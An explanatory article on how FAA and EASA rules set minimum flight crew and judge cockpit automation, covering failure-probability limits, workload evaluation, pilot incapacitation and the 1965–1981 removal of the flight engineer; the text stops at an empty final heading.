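# Certifying reduced-crew and autonomous aircraft: how FAA and EASA rules treat new automation

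## How regulators approve an aircraft and the size of its crew

In aircraft certification, a government regulator examines an aircraft's design and decides whether it is safe enough to carry people and cargo. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Separate rules govern how airlines and private owners use the aircraft afterwards, including how many pilots they must carry.

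Airliners once flew with three or more people in the cockpit and now fly with two. Manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for EASA. Each such change shifts some work from people to equipment, and a regulator has to decide whether the equipment does it well enough. People disagree about whether the rules for that decision have fallen behind the technology or are a necessary safety check. The answer may differ by rule, so it helps to know what each one does.

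### Two layers of rules

A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, the regulator's approval of a new aircraft design. The certificate comes with operating limits, including maximum weight, maximum speed and the minimum flight crew, which is the smallest crew allowed to fly the aircraft. The regulator sets that minimum mainly by judging the crew's workload.

To earn the certificate, the design must meet an airworthiness standard. In the United States, Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR) governs the procedure, and Part 25 sets the standards for transport-category aeroplanes, which include airliners and many business jets (Sovero, *Aircraft Certification*, 2026). Part 23 sets less demanding standards for small aeroplanes, currently those with at most 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of 19,000 pounds or less. The EU equivalents are CS-25 and CS-23.

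The standard used to certificate an aircraft can determine how many pilots it needs. Cessna's Citation 500 series includes small jets that look much alike, but the manufacturer certificated some under Part 23 and others under Part 25. All the Part 25 models need two pilots, according to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). The Part 23 models also need two unless they carry certain extra equipment that allows one pilot to fly them.

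The second layer consists of operating rules, which apply to whoever flies the aircraft. The most basic of these in the US, section 91.9 of 14 CFR, forbids anyone to fly an aircraft outside its operating limits, so every owner of an aircraft certificated for two pilots must fly it with two. Section 91.531, set out in eCFR's *Second in command requirements*, requires a second in command, meaning a qualified co-pilot, on any aeroplane whose type certificate requires more than one pilot, any large aeroplane, and any in the commuter category, an older class of small aeroplane with up to 19 seats. "Large" here means over 12,500 pounds, well below the weight limit of Part 23. The rule exempts any aeroplane certificated for one pilot, so a private owner may fly a large jet alone if the manufacturer wins single-pilot approval for it.

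Section 121.385 forbids airlines to fly with fewer crew than the aircraft's approved minimum. It also sets its own floor: "The minimum pilot crew is two pilots" (*Composition of flight crew*, CustomsMobile; *Composition of flight crew*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Even if a manufacturer persuaded the FAA that one pilot can safely handle a new airliner, every US airline that bought it would still have to put two in the cockpit.

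A third US rule, section 135.99, requires charter and commuter operators to have a second in command on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats (eCFR, *Composition of flight crew*). The EU threshold is almost the same but also depends on engine type. For commercial flights at night or under instrument flight rules (the procedures for flying without relying on the view outside), the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires two pilots in every turbojet and in every turboprop with more than nine passenger seats. Airliners almost always fly under instrument rules, so in practice the requirement covers them all. Rutten and colleagues describe it as still in force in 2025.

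Below that line, the original 2012 text of the EU regulation allows a single pilot, with conditions on the pilot rather than the aircraft. The pilot needs at least 50 hours under instrument rules on that type or class of aeroplane, including 10 in command. Within the previous 90 days, the pilot must also have either made five instrument flights alone, including three instrument approaches, or passed a check. The operator must train the pilot in single-pilot tasks such as handling emergencies and managing the autopilot.

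The design standard and the operating rule connect at one point, Appendix D to Part 25, which lists what the FAA weighs when it sets a minimum crew. In the version on CustomsMobile from June 2026, the list includes the incapacitation of a crew member, but only where the operating rule for the flight requires two or more pilots. Because airlines must carry two pilots, an airliner's designer has to allow for one of them becoming incapacitated. Taken literally, the item would no longer apply if the operating rule required only one pilot, which is when incapacitation would matter most. Anyone amending the operating rule would have to amend the design standard too.

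### What regulators do with a design the rules did not foresee

Airworthiness standards describe the aircraft that their drafters knew, and regulators have several ways to deal with one that departs from them.

The mildest change is a new means of compliance, a method the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets an existing rule. Most FAA methods appear in advisory circulars, which do not have the force of law. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular on equipment failures, calls its methods "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance, and the agency commits to considering others. An applicant who proposes another method must persuade the agency to accept it, and the circular recommends reaching agreement early.

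When the standards contain nothing suitable for a novel feature, the regulator writes a special condition, a requirement for that one design. Under section 21.16 of 14 CFR, the FAA must write special conditions that make the design as safe as the ordinary rules would have. When a rule does exist but the design does not meet its wording, the FAA can still issue the certificate if it finds that something else about the design provides an equivalent level of safety.

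An exemption goes further, because it releases the holder from a rule that clearly applies. The applicant must show that the exemption would provide an equivalent level of safety or would not adversely affect safety, and the FAA attaches conditions. For some forty years the FAA let certain pilots fly two-pilot Citations alone, which required exempting them from both section 91.9, which enforces the limits in the type certificate, and section 91.531, which separately requires a second in command.

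A company that wants to change an existing aircraft, for instance by fitting a new autopilot, can apply for a supplemental type certificate covering the change, even if it is not the original manufacturer. The FAA decides case by case how much of the old safety evidence still holds. At a minimum, the applicant must assess how the change affects that evidence, and a major redesign may require a new plan for proving safety. If the original manufacturer will not share its data, an outside firm might have to produce a safety assessment for every part that the change affects.

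### How rare a failure has to be

In a large aeroplane, any system that takes over work from a crew member must satisfy section 25.1309, the general rule on equipment. The rule grades failure conditions, which are the effects of faults on the aircraft and the people in or near it, by severity. The more severe the condition, the less probable it must be. The FAA circular gives a numerical probability for each grade.

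| Grade | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on the crew | Term in the rule or guidance | Upper limit, average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more workload | Probable | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more workload | Remote | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too overloaded or distressed to do their tasks reliably | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
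| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |

The limits are approximate. For the two rarest grades, the FAA accepts a calculated value up to three times the limit, because data on how often components fail are seldom precise. It requires no calculation for minor conditions. The European standard uses the same one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic conditions, according to a summary by the training firm Sassofia (2024). Section 23.2510, which covers small aeroplanes, uses the same scale of terms (CustomsMobile, *Equipment, systems, and installations*).

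The figure of one in a billion began as a rough calculation. According to the FAA, British officials certifying Concorde in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They wanted the new aircraft to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. Adding up every possible hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them. This allowed each condition to occur at most once in a billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

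A probability "per flight hour" is an average over a whole fleet. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, flies 75 million hours. A catastrophic condition exactly at its limit would occur 0.075 times on average in that fleet, so there is about a 7 per cent chance that it happens at least once. A hazardous condition at its limit would occur seven or eight times, and a major one 750 times, a little less than once per aircraft.

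In a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flown as many hours as those in the smaller fleet, the chance of seeing that one catastrophic condition rises to about 31 per cent. If the design had a hundred such conditions, all at the probability limit, the expected number of accidents in the smaller fleet would be seven or eight.

Nobody can test for such rates, because one aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate them from how the parts are arranged. Suppose two independent channels control a vital function, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and a typical flight lasts five hours. The chance of losing both on one flight is (5 × 10⁻⁵)², or 2.5 in a billion. Dividing by five hours gives 0.5 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit. If one channel is instead a silent standby that mechanics check only every 1,000 hours,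 there is on average a 1 in 200 chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it. The rate rises to 50 in a billion per hour, fifty times the limit. Because hidden failures can raise the risk this much, the rule requires designers to eliminate them where practical.

Section 25.1309 also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, even if its calculated probability is very low. The designer must assume that any one component will fail on any flight. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that the agency never expects it to happen.

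Failure rates suit mechanical parts and circuits better than software, whose faults are mistakes in design. When a system is too complex for engineers to test every possible state, the FAA accepts development assurance instead. Developers must show that they wrote down the requirements, checked that they were right and verified that the finished system meets them. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences. Software that learns from data does not fit this method easily, because much of its behaviour comes from training rather than written requirements.

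These rules change slowly. An advisory working group recommended changes to section 25.1309 in 2010, but the FAA did not publish the final rule until 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The accompanying circular replaced one from 1988.

### Where the pilot fits in the calculation

In many safety cases, the designer relies on the crew to notice a fault and deal with it. The designer must verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the required action does not cause excessive workload, the designer may assume in the analysis that the crew takes that action.

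The safety analysis treats a pilot's response as a yes or a no, but equipment that takes over the same task needs a failure rate, development assurance or both. An applicant trying to prove an equivalent level of safety therefore has no official figure for the human performance that the new system must match. Accident records can fill part of the gap, and the FAA relied on them in 2026 when it judged the Citation exemptions.

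Crew size also affects a fault's severity grade, because the scale measures severity partly by workload. A fault that significantly increases the workload of two pilots may overwhelm one. Its grade would then rise from major to hazardous, and it would have to be a hundred times rarer. A system that satisfies section 25.1309 with two pilots might therefore not satisfy it with one, even if its hardware is unchanged.

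### Three meanings of regulatory lag

Critics often say that certification rules lag behind the technology, which can mean three things. A rule may forbid an arrangement that an applicant could show to be safe. The regulator may have no accepted way to judge whether a new kind of system is safe. Or a rule may allow a system whose danger no one has examined.

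## The workload test for minimum crew

Section 25.1523 of 14 CFR, the US rule on crew size for large aeroplanes, requires a minimum flight crew "sufficient for safe operation". The size of that crew depends on the workload on each crew member, how easily the appropriate crew member can reach and use the necessary controls, and the kind of operation for which the FAA approves the aeroplane, such as flight at night or in icing. The rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Minimum flight crew*, sets no number of pilots and no maximum workload, and refers to Appendix D of Part 25 for the criteria.

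### What counts as workload

The full list is in CustomsMobile's *Appendix D to Part 25*, which starts with six functions that any crew performs. The crew must control the flight path (the aircraft's height, direction and speed), avoid collisions, navigate, communicate with air traffic control and others, operate and monitor the engines and other systems, and make command decisions, such as whether to divert to another airport.

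Ten factors then affect how hard those functions are:

- how easily the crew can reach and work the controls, including the emergency fuel shut-off valves
- how easily they can see the instruments and failure warnings, and how far these point to the right remedy
- the number, urgency and complexity of procedures, especially managing fuel to keep the aircraft in balance
- how hard, and for how long, the crew must concentrate or exert themselves, both in normal flight and when something fails
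- how much they must monitor fuel, electrical, de-icing and other systems en route
- tasks that take someone away from their station, such as an emergency in another compartment
- how far the systems isolate a fault or switch to a backup automatically, so that the crew need not act to keep hydraulic or electric power
- the workload from communications and navigation
- the chance that one emergency leads to another and adds work
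- incapacitation of a crew member, where the operating rule requires at least two pilots

The FAA assumes the aeroplane will fly under instrument rules unless the applicant asks for a more limited approval, so a designer cannot reduce the assessed workload by assuming clear skies.

Only one entry in this list concerns automation, and it covers equipment that spares the crew a task after a failure. Modern automation also creates tasks, because pilots have to program it, watch it and step in when it does something unexpected. An evaluator can count that work under monitoring or concentration, but has to think to do so.

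The FAA last amended both the section and the appendix in 1965, and the appendix still had that wording in June 2026. The European standard also has an Appendix D, and its CS 25.1523 has the same title as the FAA section (EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)*, 2023). The newest edition of CS-25 listed in EASA's *Initial Airworthiness and Environmental Protection* is Amendment 28, from December 2023. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) proposes 20 more changes, including one to the provisions on crew alerts, but lists none for the minimum-crew rule or its appendix.

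Section 25.1523 does not forbid a smaller crew, so whether the FAA can reliably measure workload matters more than the age of the rule's wording.

### How the FAA tests a proposed crew

The method is in the FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), an advisory circular that grew out of a 1981 recommendation by a presidential task force. The agency still listed it as active in January 2026. It covers new models, later versions of existing ones, and modifications that cut the crew of an approved aeroplane or add substantially to any crew member's workload. The FAA may soon need it for such a modification. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reported in October that the agency could explore a supplemental type certificate to let one pilot fly the two-pilot Citations.

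The manufacturer usually sets the crew size when it starts the design, and the FAA's evaluation checks that choice. If the evaluation reveals a problem, the FAA expects the manufacturer will probably redesign a system or change a procedure to spread the work more evenly. The agency therefore wants to discuss workload early, while the cockpit is still easy to change.

Before anyone flies the aeroplane, the applicant analyses the design on paper. One method the FAA accepts is time-line analysis, which expresses workload as a percentage of the time available. The analyst picks parts of the flight where timing matters, including some emergencies, lists the tasks each pilot must do and adds up the time they take.

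Suppose air traffic control changes the landing runway during an approach, and the crew has three minutes to set up for the new one. The times below are invented and are in seconds. The pilot flying steers, and the pilot monitoring handles most other tasks. The last column adds equipment that receives the new clearance as a text message and loads most of it into the flight computer.

| Task | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring | One pilot alone | One pilot with new automation |
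|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer and control speed | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Talk to air traffic control | 0 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Enter the new runway in the computer | 0 | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Check the entries | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Set flaps and landing gear | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Run the landing checklist | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Call out heights and speeds | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 120 | 170 | 125 |
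| Share of the 180 seconds | 53% | 67% | 94% | 69% |
| Work falling in the first 60 seconds | 40 (67%) | 55 (92%) | 85 (142%) | 50 (83%) |

The pilot alone in the older cockpit has just enough time to finish everything in the three minutes. But the first minute contains 85 seconds of work, so some of it has to wait. The FAA therefore considers the method worthless unless the analyst determines the available time accurately.

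The FAA sets no percentage at which a pilot counts as overloaded, and it does not accept any absolute standard for judging task times. The times show where a new design has added work, so that later tests can concentrate there.

Time-line analysis works well for actions an observer can see, such as moving a control or typing, but much less well for command decisions, which are mostly thinking. It can also make the loss of a safeguard look like a reduction in workload. In the example, the pilot flying alone spends less time checking entries and none calling out heights, because there is nobody to check or call to.

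### Comparison, test flights and ratings

The times have no pass mark, so the FAA's most common reason for accepting a new cockpit is that it compares well with an older one proven in service. Evaluators test both in scenarios that use the new features. They also review the older aeroplane's service record so that the new design does not repeat its problems.

The FAA's *Minimum Flight Crew* (2005), the equivalent circular for small aeroplanes, describes three ways to assess the workload in a new cockpit. Pilots can fly the new cockpit and an older one to compare them directly, fly only the new one and compare it with their memory of the older one, or judge the new one on its own. If they rate the workload as no higher than in the older cockpit, the FAA can typically assume that it is acceptable.

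The two circulars start by assuming different crew sizes. Most small aeroplanes have always had one pilot, and the FAA thinks it is unlikely to require a second unless it considers the design unsafe for one. Its workload test for these aircraft mainly identifies displays and controls that need changing.

The FAA settles the minimum crew for large aeroplanes only after experienced pilots have flown the aircraft. It strongly recommends including airline pilots who routinely fly similar types, since test pilots may judge differently. The flights should resemble real service, with busy airports, bad weather, night departures, missed approaches, diversions and duty days of realistic length. On some flights, the aeroplane takes off with equipment already out of order, in combinations that an airline would be allowed to dispatch. The evaluators then simulate further failures, chosen through earlier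 simulator or analytical studies.

The pilots and observers fill in questionnaires, and observers may also record errors, missed calls and trouble with checklists. The FAA thinks pilots, conditions and reference aeroplanes vary too much for precise measurement, so it asks evaluators to rank each factor in Appendix D coarsely against either a baseline model or their impression of similar current aeroplanes. A higher workload alone does not fail the design. For the design to pass, the certification team must agree that properly trained pilots can do everything on the list.

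The result is therefore a structured expert opinion. Ratings can capture mental effort that timing tasks would miss, but a test programme contains too few flights to reveal rare overloads. If pilots became overloaded once every 67 flight hours on average, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no overloads in a 200-hour programme.

### When there is no suitable cockpit to compare

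In 1993, the FAA acknowledged that comparison with an older cockpit "may have a lesser value" if a design significantly changes the level of automation or the pilots' duties. The applicant may then need realistic simulation or flight tests to establish how long normal and emergency tasks take. If traditional tests cannot assess a change, the manufacturer should propose another method and supply data showing that it is valid and reliable.

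This is a serious difficulty for a one-pilot airliner, because the comparison sets the pass mark and there is no one-pilot airliner in service to compare it with. The nearest examples are the small jets that the FAA has certificated for one pilot under Part 23, which are much lighter and carry far fewer people. A two-pilot airliner is also a poor reference, because its pilots divide the work and check each other.

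In the example, a pilot alone with the new automation has 125 seconds of work, only five more than the busier pilot in a two-pilot cockpit. An evaluator who called these workloads equivalent would miss that the busier pilot doesn't have to steer and can hand a task to the other pilot when something goes wrong. If the automation fails just as the runway changes, the pilot alone must do all 170 seconds of work by hand. If noticing and diagnosing the fault takes another 20 seconds, the pilot has 190 seconds of work and 180 seconds to do it.

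The FAA has no agreed standard yet for judging a cockpit this different, and it could hardly have written one for a design that nobody had submitted. Letting applicants choose the method leaves room for new designs, but they cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

### If a pilot becomes incapacitated

Low workload does not protect a flight if its only pilot becomes incapacitated. When the operating rule requires two pilots, the FAA wants the test programme to include the total incapacitation of one of them at any point in the flight. The applicant must show that the remaining crew can continue and land safely, at the planned destination or elsewhere.

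One pilot can land a two-pilot airliner that has passed this test, but that does not make one pilot an adequate normal crew. The FAA treats the loss of a pilot as an emergency in itself, and the applicant need not combine it with every other failure in the test programme. A one-pilot airliner would start each flight in that condition, and its pilot would have to cope with any further failures.

The circular includes figures from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, for January 1980 to July 1989:

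| Kind of flight | Incapacitations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Private and other general flying (Part 91) | 262 | 180 |
| Charter and commuter (Part 135) | 32 | 32 |
| Airline (Part 121) | 51 | None: the other pilot recovered the aircraft |

In the NTSB data, all the deaths occurred on single-pilot flights. This is good evidence that a second pilot usually saves the aircraft. The data can't be used to calculate the risk of flying alone, because the circular does not include hours flown. Dividing deaths by incapacitations would not give a fatality rate either, since one crash may kill several people.

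The groups differ in more than crew size. Airline pilots must meet stricter medical standards than private pilots, and they fly better-equipped aircraft. A private pilot who fell ill and landed safely may never have appeared in accident data, which would make flying alone look more dangerous than it is.

Even the airline record is not conclusive. If the second pilot failed to save the aircraft in one case out of 18, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of 51 successes in a row. Later evidence is consistent with the counts, however. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, reports in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of its *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine*, that five pilots on US scheduled airlines died in the cockpit between 1993 and 1998, and that none of those deaths led to damage or an operational incident.

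Milder cases are far more common. In surveys of more than 3,000 airline pilots in 1968 and 1988, about 30 per cent said they had been incapacitated during a flight, mostly by stomach or bowel trouble. Only about 4 per cent considered it a direct threat to safety.

### The 1 per cent rule

Aviation doctors use a calculation called the 1 per cent rule to decide whether a pilot with a medical condition may keep flying. The target is at most one fatal accident, from any cause, in ten million flying hours. Human failure is allowed to account for a tenth of that risk, and medical incapacitation for a tenth of human failure. A pilot's incapacitation may therefore cause a fatal accident no more than once in a billion hours. The limit for a catastrophic equipment failure is the same, though engineers calculated it differently.

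The rule then assumes a one-hour flight in which only the first and last three minutes are critical. It also assumes that incapacitations occur at random times, so one in ten falls in those six minutes. The other pilot is assumed to take over safely every time during the rest of the flight, and usually in the critical minutes, when one in a hundred incapacitations leads to a fatal accident.

One incapacitation in 1,000 therefore ends in a fatal accident (1/10 × 1/100). A limit of one fatal accident in a billion hours then allows each pilot an incapacitation risk of one in a million per hour. The number of hours in a year, 8,760, is rounded to 10,000 in the rule, so the yearly limit is 10,000 times one in a million, or 1 per cent.

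The one-in-a-hundred assumption comes from a British airline's simulator study, published in 1984, of more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations at critical moments. In the roughly 800 cases without another major failure, one in 400 ended in a simulated crash. ICAO uses the more pessimistic one in a hundred because crews in a simulator could expect something to happen. But the rule is slightly generous when both pilots are at the 1 per cent limit. One of them then becomes incapacitated twice in a million hours, so the risk for the flight is two in a billion per hour.

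The calculation fails without a second pilot. If a lone pilot's incapacitation always ends in a crash, a pilot at the 1 per cent limit has a fatal accident from this cause once in a million hours, a thousand times the target rate. To meet the target through good health alone, the pilot's risk of incapacitation would have to be about one in 100,000 a year. ICAO does not think medical screening alone could reduce the hazard enough, even with much stricter standards.

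Some countries let private pilots fly alone under the 1 per cent rule because they accept a lower level of safety for private flying. ICAO does not accept the rule for a pilot who carries the public alone.

Equipment could in principle replace the second pilot in the calculation. On the same assumptions, it would have to save the flight in 999 of every 1,000 incapacitations. That success rate is far easier to test than a failure rate of one in a billion hours, but the equipment would also have to recognise that the pilot was incapacitated.

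In a two-pilot cockpit, each pilot can watch the other for signs of incapacitation. ICAO advises pilots to suspect a subtle incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond properly to two calls, or to a single call about a significant departure from the procedure or flight path. A pilot in that state may look well and be unaware of any problem. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) warned in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that, for flights with one pilot awake in the cruise, sensors and algorithms cannot yet detect incapacitation reliably. They also concluded that regulators need a new method of assessing medical risk, because the current one assumes two pilots in the cockpit.

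### Why no airliner has a minimum crew of one

Part 25 does not forbid certifying an airliner for one pilot. The FAA acknowledged this in 1993 but said it had been "reluctant to approve this operation", citing the consequences of pilot incapacitation, the accident record and the aeroplane's intended use.

That reluctance is a policy that an applicant could try to overcome with evidence. The incapacitation figures support it for airliners in which the pilot is the only safeguard. They are weak evidence about an aeroplane that could detect the problem and land itself, because no aircraft in those accidents could do so. A manufacturer would therefore need new evidence on both workload and incapacitation. Section 121.385 would still require US airlines to carry two pilots.

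### Designing for crew error

Workload evaluations raise human-factors questions about how well people can work with the equipment. For example, a pilot with plenty of time can still enter the wrong altitude. When the FAA wrote its 1993 circular, Part 25 had no rule specifically on these questions, and evaluators tended to deal with them as part of the minimum-crew decision.

Regulators later wrote a separate rule on cockpit equipment, CS 25.1302 in Europe (2007) and section 25.1302 in the US (2013). The applicant must show that qualified, trained crew members can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is intended for. Controls and information must be clear, and accessible when the task requires them. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. Where safety depends on it, the crew must be able to tell what effect their actions have had.

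The most novel requirement is that the equipment must, as far as practicable, help the crew manage errors that a designer can reasonably expect in service. For example, an altitude selector might display the new value prominently and let the pilot correct it before the aircraft responds. The rule does not cover lapses of skill in manual flying, or malicious and reckless acts.

EASA improved its guidance on this rule for large aeroplanes in Amendment 28. It drew on lessons from recent certification projects and on a version of the guidance that it had adapted for helicopters (EASA, *Regular update of CS-25*, 2023).

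Section 25.1302 would matter more with one pilot, because no second pilot would be there to catch mistakes. But it does not set a crew size or an acceptable error rate. An applicant can satisfy it by showing that the equipment helps pilots notice and correct mistakes, without measuring how many they would miss when flying alone.

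## The removal of the flight engineer, 1965 to 1981

Before the FAA based crew size on workload, the United States based it on aeroplane weight. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certificated for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. The date and weight are from the chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). The flight engineer was a third crew member who managed the engines, fuel and other systems, usually from a separate panel behind the pilots.

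### A rule based on weight

The first flight engineers were mechanics, whom Pan American carried in the 1930s to make repairs at remote airfields. On four-engine airliners, engineers took on a new purpose, which was to reduce the pilots' workload. In the FAA's staff magazine, FAA World (1981), agency historian Nick Komons reported the pilots' own count of cockpit items. The twin-engine DC-3 had 188 items that needed a pilot's attention and the DC-6 had 445. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but its engineer looked after 395 of them, leaving 234 for the two pilots.

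After a series of fatal crashes in 1947, a board appointed by President Truman recommended that the regulator consider a third crew member, and the weight rule followed. Komons considered the rule arbitrary because workload depends on cockpit layout. The threshold also excluded the 73,000-pound DC-4, the type involved in most of the crashes. The DC-6 was heavy enough to need an engineer but had no engineer's panel, so the engineer sat on a folding seat between the pilots, out of reach of any switch. American Airlines asked for an exemption, but the regulator refused, reasoning that the engineer provided an extra pair of eyes.

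The rule did not specify whether the engineer should be a pilot or a mechanic, and rival unions fought over the seat for more than a decade. To end the dispute, some airlines put a fourth person, with no real duties, in the cockpit of their first jets. By the mid-1960s the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, had secured the third seat for its members at all but four airlines, so any proposal to remove the engineer threatened pilots' jobs.

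In April 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with the workload criteria of Appendix D for aircraft certificated after 1 January 1964. Douglas had sent photographs of a two-person DC-9 cockpit to the agency in May 1963, and the FAA approved the aircraft for two pilots in November 1965.

The weight rule may not have blocked the DC-9, which has two engines, because Komons describes the rule as covering only four-engine airliners. If it did block the DC-9, it would be a clear case of a rule forbidding something that an applicant could show to be safe. Either way, the FAA replaced it within two years of Douglas's first submission.

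### Where the engineer's work went

Part of the engineer's work had already disappeared. Modern airliners did not need repairs in flight or at remote airfields, and by the late 1940s automatic carburettors and direct gauges for fuel flow and engine power had made piston engines easier to manage. Douglas simplified the DC-9's systems and put every flight control within reach of both pilots and every indicator within their view. Komons explains in a second FAA World article (1981) that the FAA could drop the weight rule because most of the engineer's duties "could either be automated or safely turned over to the pilots".

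For the 757 and 767, Boeing went further and said that automatic equipment would run the aircraft's systems, monitor them and report their condition more reliably than a third person could. ALPA replied that much of the engineer's work would move to the two pilots, who would have less system information continuously in view.

Both descriptions partly fit the aircraft of the time. Two airline pilots who flew the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 with digital flight controls, testified in 1981 that its new equipment reduced their workload but they still had to monitor it.

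### Approved for two, flown with three

The FAA certificated the Boeing 737 for two pilots in December 1967. A year earlier, ALPA had adopted a policy that all new jet airliners, except stretched versions of existing twin-engine types, must have three pilots. ALPA used a series of labour arbitrations to put a third pilot on the 737s of six airlines. According to Komons, the airlines could not assign that pilot any essential task, because an FAA inspector could claim the seat without notice.

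| Airline | How the third pilot left the 737 |
|---|---|
| Aloha | An arbitrator approved two in 1971, citing light traffic and fair weather on its routes |
| Piedmont | Its pilots accepted two in return for higher pay and shorter hours |
| Frontier | Its pilots accepted two in a 1976 contract |
| Wien Air Alaska | Its pilots struck for 21 months from 1977 before accepting two |
| United | Flew with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* |
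| Western | Still flew with three in mid-1981 |

United received its first 737 in February 1968 and flew the type with a third pilot for about 13 years, although the FAA had approved it for two. Labour agreements kept the third pilot on board, since a union contract can require more pilots than the type certificate does.

Komons cites an estimate that a third pilot could cost $200,000 a year for each aircraft, because an airline needed four crews to keep one jet in full use. Airlines also wanted new, fuel-efficient jets, and a third pilot's salary would offset part of the fuel savings.

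### How the FAA approved the DC-9-80

Douglas applied for approval of the DC-9-80 in August 1977, as an amendment to the original DC-9 certificate. The DC-9-50 was the comparison aircraft for workload, and the FAA had approved it for a crew of two after six days of test flights over a typical airline route.

The FAA judged that ten changes in the new cockpit reduced workload. Nine eliminated a task. The tenth replaced the autopilot, automatic throttle and two other systems with a single digital system run by two computers, either of which could do the whole job. Douglas thought that two other changes, to the flap and trim controls, slightly increased workload. Its time-line analysis showed less total work than in the DC-9-50, although the company conceded that the method does not capture mental effort.

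The flight tests lasted more than 1,000 hours, and the FAA took part in 40 per cent of them. They included a "mini-airline", in which each crew flew for three days in a row, with longer hours and more landings than most airlines would schedule. The crews used busy airports by day and night and dealt with late changes of approach, equipment failures and a simulated pilot incapacitation. All the evaluators agreed that two pilots could fly the aircraft safely, and the FAA approved it in August 1980.

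ALPA objected that the FAA had used test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots and that average workload figures hid the peaks. It also wanted crews of two and three to fly the same realistic scenarios in a simulator. Its most serious objection was that the pilots in the tests had made numerous errors although their workload never became high, and it asked how many they would make under heavy workload.

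The FAA answered that it had neither suitable simulators nor a proven way to measure error rates. The task force that later reviewed the decision accepted this and found that Douglas had used the best generally accepted methods of the time, though the company could have added others. That was a reasonable defence of the FAA's conduct, but it did not answer ALPA's question about errors.

### The President's Task Force

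ALPA called a nationwide stoppage for about 1 March 1981. It dropped the plan after the government promised that a presidential commission, rather than the FAA, would settle the crew question, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (6)*. *Flying the Line*, a history of the union, describes the threatened shutdown as a bluff by ALPA's president, J. J. O'Donnell, to win concessions from the new administration.

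President Reagan appointed the task force on 5 March. In his memorandum, he cited the growth of air travel and explained that the FAA, which would ordinarily decide such questions, had no administrator or deputy at the time. He did not mention the strike threat. John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, chaired the task force. The other members were Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf, the Air Force's inspector general. They had 120 days to review the DC-9-80 decision and advise on two-person crews for the 757, the 767 and other new jets.

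The panel's members drew their staff largely from NASA and the Air Force to avoid people with an interest in the outcome. They visited manufacturers in the US and Europe, rode in the cockpits of two- and three-crew aircraft and tried the 767's systems in a simulator. They held ten days of public hearings in Washington, at which unions, airlines and manufacturers testified. The panel could question witnesses, but opponents could not cross-examine one another.

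ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third person added a safety margin, but they did not generally argue that two-person crews were unsafe. They said that two pilots could become overloaded in busy or unexpected situations, and that automation often added work and failed more than its makers admitted. A third person could look out for other aircraft, deal with interruptions from the cabin and help if a pilot became incapacitated.

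The manufacturers and most of the airlines that testified replied that two-crew jets had a safety record at least as good as that of three-crew jets. They said a third crew member with little to do could become bored and distract the pilots, and had a poor view outside. They thought the solution to interruptions was to stop interrupting the crew. The task force noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

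The three members reported unanimously on 2 July 1981, a day before the deadline. They found that two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80, that safety did not justify adding a third crew member, and that the FAA had certificated the aircraft properly. They said only that the 757, 767 and Airbus A310 could "potentially" be safe with two pilots as designed, because none had yet gone through certification. They did not think an aircraft's size alone justified a larger crew, even on long flights, provided that flights longer than about eight hours carried relief pilots.

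### What the safety record could support

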